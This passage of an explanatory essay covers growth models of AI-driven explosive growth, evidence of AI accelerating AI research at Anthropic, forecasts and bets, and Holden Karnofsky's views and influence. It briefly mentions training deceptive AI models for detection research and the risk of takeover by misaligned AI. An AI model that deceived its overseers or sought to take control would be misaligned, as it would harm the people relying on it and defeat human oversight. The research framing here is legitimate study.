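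Davidson gave less than a 50% chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth. This was the most important number in the dispute, but he said he had spent very little time on the question.

### How much a bottleneck holds back

The effect of a bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for a shortage of another. When it is below 1, people spend a smaller share of their money on something as it gets cheaper, as they did with corn. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a value of 0.5 for the tasks that make up the economy, but published estimates fall both below and above 1.

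At 0.5 the arithmetic is simple. If AI multiplies output by x in a share f of all tasks and the other tasks stay as they are, total output is multiplied by

1 / (f/x + 1 − f)

As x grows without limit, this approaches 1/(1 − f). Similarly, if one leg takes up half of a journey's time, even making that leg instantaneous would only halve the total time.

| Share of tasks with unlimited output | Total output multiplied by | Yearly growth if spread over 10 years | Yearly growth if spread over 30 years |
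|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 7% | 2% |
| 90% | 10 | 26% | 8% |
| 99% | 100 | 58% | 17% |

Karnofsky worries about AI that does only 99% of the work. The last 1% would limit the total gain to a factor of 100, but reaching that limit within 17 years would still mean growth above 30% a year.

The results depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones told Davidson that unlimited productivity in half of all tasks would raise income by only 50%, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.37. Davidson used an elasticity of two thirds and got a fourfold increase. The gain would also be larger if workers moved out of the automated tasks. If they all did equally useful work in the other half, output there would double, and at an elasticity of 0.5 total output would rise fourfold instead of twofold. Moving workers would not help where output is limited by time or physical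 speed, as in several of Jones's examples.

For growth to stay above 30%, the unautomated share of tasks has to keep shrinking. At an elasticity of 0.5, and without any movement of workers, it must fall by about 23% every year, which would take automation from 90% of tasks to 97.5% in just over five years.

### The models of 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth, using the same 30% threshold as Davidson. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* describes their review and Davidson's report as useful thought experiments with limited methods. Economists have since built models that include bottlenecks from the start.

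*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) summarizes two growth models that seem to contradict each other. In the model by Charles Jones (not Davidson's reviewer) and Chris Tonetti, AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so the tasks still left to slowly improving human labor, which economists call weak links, hold back growth. Davidson and three co-authors find that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

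The shrinking share in the calculation above shows how both can be right. A weak link limits growth until people or machines remove it, and explosive growth requires them to keep removing weak links. Economists can use theory to calculate how fast this must happen, but they need evidence about AI to judge whether it will.

### Can AI research speed itself up?

Automation would probably advance faster if AI improved itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Davidson, 2026) considers what would happen if AI did all AI research while the supply of computers stayed fixed.

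The outcome depends on the return to research effort, r (λ/β in the earlier equation), which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles each time research effort doubles. Doubling software quality also doubles the effective number of AI researchers, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. Requiring r to be above 1 is stricter than the condition for acceleration in a fully automated economy, where people can also build more machines.

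Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate from the average of these estimates that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about a year and a half.

The uncertainty is large enough to reverse this result, because the 90% intervals for two of the three areas extend below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. The data also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more computers. Chan and colleagues note that the estimates could also be too low, since most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. If useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, a fixed supply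 of computers could prevent an explosion.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI ability on an index where each additional point requires algorithms that are about 15% better. They assume that r is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. On that assumption, each point must make AI research at least 15% more productive to keep progress accelerating without more people or computers. They roughly estimate that each point has made research 9% more productive since the arrival of coding agents (AI systems that write and run software), and the figure has been rising.

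So the loop was probably not yet self-sustaining, but the margin is uncertain. If r were 1.4, near the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, the threshold would fall to about 11%.

Even a self-sustaining loop might not make the economy grow faster. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve AI, from broad abilities, which raise output elsewhere. Computers can quickly check whether a new algorithm runs faster, so AI can practice such work repeatedly. Much other work gives slower or less clear feedback. AI could therefore improve rapidly at AI research, mathematics and programming while its effect on GDP (gross domestic product, the national equivalent of GWP) remained small.

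Ordinary research is also slow to raise GDP. In every scenario Korinek and colleagues model, faster discovery adds well under 1% to labor productivity by 2030, because research still needs physical work and new ideas take time to accumulate. They consider these estimates a likely lower bound, since their model omits some feedback between research and automation.

### Forecasts for the next decade

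Some people at AI companies expect much faster growth soon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested 10–15% a year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) reply that growth above 10% is "extremely unlikely" in the next 10–15 years and that 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. An economy growing at 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years, while one growing at 16.6% becomes ten times larger in 15 years and a hundred times larger in 30.

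Unlike Benjamin Jones in his review, they do not doubt that AI is becoming extremely capable. They also accept that an ordinary textbook model can produce an explosion. Their objection is that such a model works only if five assumptions hold together:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, instead of shifting toward scarce materials, messy jobs or services in which they value human contact.
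- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

The second assumption restates the bottleneck problem, while the third adds a risk missing from the simple equations, in which people reinvest a fixed share of output. The assumption about research seems too strict for growth that only just reaches double digits. In the Y = A·K example, growth reaches 10% once machines produce 40% of their own value each year, not far above the starting figure of a third. The five assumptions also aren't independent, since AI that automated research could speed up automation elsewhere. Still, the argument is strong over 10–15 years, and Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

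Benjamin Moll, though not Alex Imas, has also bet on his view. According to the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Andrew Ho have staked $240,000 against $60,000 from Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter through the end of 2033, US output per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached up to a year earlier. Because the comparison is with the previous peak, a rebound from a recession would not count.

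At odds of 4 to 1, the fast-growth side breaks even on average if it has a 20% chance of winning. The bet's threshold is half of Davidson's and applies to a single country, so MacAskill's side could win without explosive growth in Davidson's sense. Karnofsky's forecast for the century could also still come true if MacAskill's side loses in 2033.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* presents three scenarios for the United States, based on the model by Korinek and colleagues.

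| Scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | Economic growth | Workers' share of income, now about 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | +1.6% | less than half a point above normal | 59.4% |
| Substantial | +8.3% | about twice the normal rate | 56.1% |
| Extreme | +32.4% | reaches 15% a year | 45.2% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios, so they are not forecasts. In the extreme one, US growth comes close to the threshold in Moll's bet, and nearly one in five workers in office and professional jobs is unemployed. Anthropic says this scenario would probably require self-improving AI and rapid adoption by businesses. Some economists who reviewed the work considered it a thought experiment, while others thought the model might understate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

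None of the scenarios includes highly capable robots, which is largely why the model stops at 2030. The equation Y = A·K assumes that machines can do both physical and office work, so even the extreme scenario falls short of the full automation that the theory of explosive growth depends on.

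## What has happened since 2021: AI research, economic growth and the series' influence

AI systems now do much of the work of building new AI systems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. The share was 1% in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, and by August about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research but did none of it entirely on its own.

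The 26% figure covers one field at one company, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic is a quarter of the way to PASTA. Anthropic's own models also supplied the ratings behind it, and Anthropic sells the product they were rating. The rapid rise since March is more informative than the level, provided the models rated the work the same way throughout.

Leading a project includes deciding what to try next. Anthropic compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers at difficult points in real research sessions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These were choices within a project. People still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute published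 in November 2026.

### How much faster AI research has become

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It reviewed data on performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration.

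The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

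Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall AI progress would imply a much larger speed-up of the researchers. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI improves partly because companies train it with more computing power and partly because researchers find better algorithms. Suppose computing power contributes c to the rate of progress and algorithms contribute m. If the total doubles while c stays the same, algorithms must contribute c + 2m, which is 2 + c/m times as much as before. If computing power originally contributed between half as much as algorithms and the same amount, this is a factor of 2.5 to 3. Cotra widens the range to 2–3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

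Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, in which case labor must increase by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she puts the current figure at roughly ten, meaning that a researcher gets ten days of work done in one. Anthropic employees informally report about twelve.

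The result depends heavily on METR's central estimate. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same calculation gives a labor speed-up of about 2.6 to 3.2 times, before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find. In Cotra's numbers, a tenfold increase in research labor only doubles the pace of progress, which implies a bottleneck. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but that is a short period, and the finding covers only AI research.

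### Mathematics, laboratories and factories

AI has also contributed original ideas to mathematics. By October 2026 people had used it to propose solutions to several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, and the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Clark (2026) lists these examples in *Import AI 477* and notes that AI supplied core insights in many cases. These insights are strong evidence that AI can contribute ideas specialists had missed, which a high score on a programming test would not show.

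But mathematicians don't need a laboratory, and other people or a computer can check a proof line by line. In biology, researchers have used AI to design viruses from scratch and to find drug candidates, but they still have to test them. AI systems can increasingly operate laboratory equipment remotely, which could speed up this testing. Anthropic's and METR's figures don't cover any of this work, or manufacturing, mining or waiting for a regulator's approval. These omissions matter a great deal to Karnofsky's case because his reply to the problem of full automation relied on AI improving physical products such as solar panels and robots.

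In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky explained why AI's performance gets measured in AI research before other fields. To learn how well AI can do robotics research, somebody would have to keep giving it money, help and equipment and record the results, and he knew of nobody doing so. AI companies run the equivalent experiment on their own work every day. AI research therefore has the best data, but it is also the field where these companies try hardest, so it may be a poor guide to the rest of science.

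### Economic growth

Official figures put economic growth at about a tenth of the threshold for explosive growth. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put world growth at 3.3% in 2024 and projected 3.2% for 2025 and 3.1% for 2026. The US economy grew by 2.8% in 2024, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

AI companies have grown much faster, but from a small base. In December 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualized revenue of about $30.5 billion, several times as much as a year earlier. That is about 0.03% of the world economy, which exceeds $100 trillion.

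In economic models with bottlenecks, growth also stays ordinary until machines can do nearly everything. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, unlimited AI output in a tenth of all tasks would raise total output by only about 11%. Normal growth in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against a forecast that gave even odds of transformative AI by 2060 and extends to 2100. It isn't evidence for the forecast either, because growth would also be normal today if AI were never going to make it explosive.

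The progress in AI research makes an early date for PASTA more likely, but it is little evidence of how strongly PASTA would affect the economy. No one can yet test whether economic growth would stay near 3% for years after AI took over nearly all research, including the work in laboratories and factories, but that result would weaken Karnofsky's case the most.

### How the forecasters have changed their dates

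Cotra has repeatedly moved her forecasts earlier. Her 2020 report estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050, and in a 2022 update she moved her own median to about 2040. In January 2026 she estimated a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. She thought that dismissing them in January would nearly halt progress.

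A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that her January forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". By November she had calculated that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a simple extrapolation, which she calls naive, leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts this as a serious possibility but adds that the estimates could be wrong or new bottlenecks could appear.

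These forecasts do not all concern the same event. Cotra originally defined transformative AI by its effect on economic growth, but a company could automate its AI research with little immediate effect on the rest of the economy. Her recent forecasts strongly suggest that she now expects powerful AI sooner, but they don't give a new date for explosive growth.

In the July 2025 interview, Karnofsky focused on what would happen once AI could do AI research as well as people. He gave a 50% chance that the six to twelve months after that point would bring at least as much progress as several earlier years. In an argument resembling the Duplicator, he imagined an AI company with a few dozen outstanding researchers that suddenly gains a million more like them but no additional computer chips. Skeptics expect little to change because every experiment needs chips. Karnofsky replied that companies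 already compete fiercely for a few such people, so more of them must be worth something, and that a company with abundant talent would look for improvements that need less computing power.

His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that the number of human researchers has risen enormously over fifty years without speeding up technology. Karnofsky agreed that ideas get harder to find, but he expected AI to add far more researchers than those fifty years did, enough to outweigh the difficulty. His answer works only if chips and experiments do not limit progress first, and his 50% estimate reflects his uncertainty about that.

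### What Open Philanthropy already believed

Open Philanthropy acted on this view of AI several years before Karnofsky wrote the series, when it made a $30 million grant to OpenAI, a topic of the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, a 2021 interview, Karnofsky said the reasoning behind such decisions had been scattered across conversations, whiteboards and shared documents.

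The staff began a project called worldview investigations, using reports by Roodman, Davidson and Cotra to set out the main parts of the argument so that skeptics could examine them. Their answers matter to a funder because an early date favors spending on AI safety now, while a late one strengthens the case for saving the money or giving it to other causes. Karnofsky wrote that even a 0.1% chance that the thesis was true might lead to many of the same decisions, though he wasn't sure of this and thought the real chance was much higher.

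The series explained Open Philanthropy's priorities more than it caused them. The funder's leaders already agreed with the posts, and AI became far more capable after 2021, so an increase in its AI spending since then would not be evidence that the series changed their views. The series is more likely to have influenced people outside the organization, who could read the whole case in one place. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, after Karnofsky had left.

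### The series in effective altruism

The argument spread quickly through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours devoted a podcast episode to every part of the series, and readers debated the posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. An animated film retold the argument for a wider audience, and The New York Times' *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky* introduced it to people outside the movement.

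In his 2025 interview, Karnofsky gave practical career advice based on the thesis. He listed 39 projects he wanted people to take on, such as training deceptive AI models to learn how to detect them. He said work on AI safety used to consist largely of theorizing and persuasion, but people could now choose well-defined problems and see whether they had solved them. He still advised people to look for work that suited them, and did not think everyone concerned about AI should join Anthropic.

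The series is open to the criticism that one organization's worldview shaped a whole field. Open Philanthropy chose the questions, employed the people who wrote the main reports and funded work on the problem those reports described. Karnofsky, its co-chief executive, then wrote the popular account. Agreement among these sources is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be.

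Karnofsky's best answer is that the earlier arrangement was worse. He said in 2021 that it felt "very unhealthy" to make such a bet without giving skeptics anything to read and criticize. Publication did bring outside criticism, including Garfinkel's dispute with Roodman over the early growth data and Benjamin Jones's objections to Davidson. This made the reasoning easier to challenge, but it did not change who controlled the grant money.

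### Karnofsky at Anthropic

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in early 2025. He advises the company on preparing for the risks of advanced AI. Much of his work concerns its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions Anthropic will take as its models become more capable. He also studies how people or AI systems might cause catastrophic harm and helps plan the company's security.

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that companies should commit in advance to precautions that apply once AI can do AI research. He considers that ability a warning of wider automation and easier to measure than most alternatives. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 includes a related threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets it when AI progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told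 investors in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has.

Karnofsky has a large financial interest in Anthropic. He is married to its president and co-founder, and Wiblin put the family's stake in the tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the concern about bias "totally legitimate" and said that people should judge his arguments without trusting him. The interest bears most directly on his work on the policy, since strict precautions could slow the company down. Anthropic was founded in 2021, the year the series appeared, so the interest is not new.

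Karnofsky's view of the stakes has changed little. Asked to rate humanity's handling of AI from 0 to 10, he answered "pretty close to a 0", although he gave roughly even odds that things would go well anyway. He said that if everyone shared his views, people would probably pause AI development until companies could make a strong case that it was safe. He works for a company competing to develop AI because he believes most of its competitors do not want to slow down and would be glad if it dropped out.

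Karnofsky has put more emphasis on the danger that people will use AI to seize power. A head of state with a large lead in AI might take over the world and then create digital copies of himself to supervise everyone forever. This applies the series' lock-in argument to a human ruler. Karnofsky still considers a takeover by misaligned AI more likely, but not by a wide margin.

In August 2025 Karnofsky discussed the thesis again on the Clearer Thinking podcast. According to a summary of the conversation, *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)* (2025), he said that extrapolating the whole history of growth would lead one to "project explosive growth", but added, "You could also expect things to collapse." Roodman had reached a similar conclusion.

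### A lecture at the IMF

On 17 October 2026, Jack Clark told economists, bankers and policymakers at the IMF's meeting in Bangkok, "The singularity is here." He meant that AI had begun to speed up scientific and technical progress so much that people would struggle to keep up. Clark argued that research productivity had fallen for half a century as ideas became harder to find, and that AI could reverse the decline by doing more of the research. He expected the change to spread from software to science and robotics, and to affect how often people invent technologies that create new industries.

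This is much the same mechanism as PASTA, which Karnofsky had found hard to explain in 2021 to people who had never heard of it. Clark's invitation to give the lecture shows that such claims are now heard at a major economic institution, though the economists in the audience may not have agreed with them. Clark also co-founded Anthropic, which benefits when people expect a great deal from AI, and he acknowledged that he was both describing the change and helping to bring it about. The series is not solely responsible for the idea's spread, since Clark traced the idea to the writer Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that machines more intelligent than people would create still more intelligent ones at an increasing pace.
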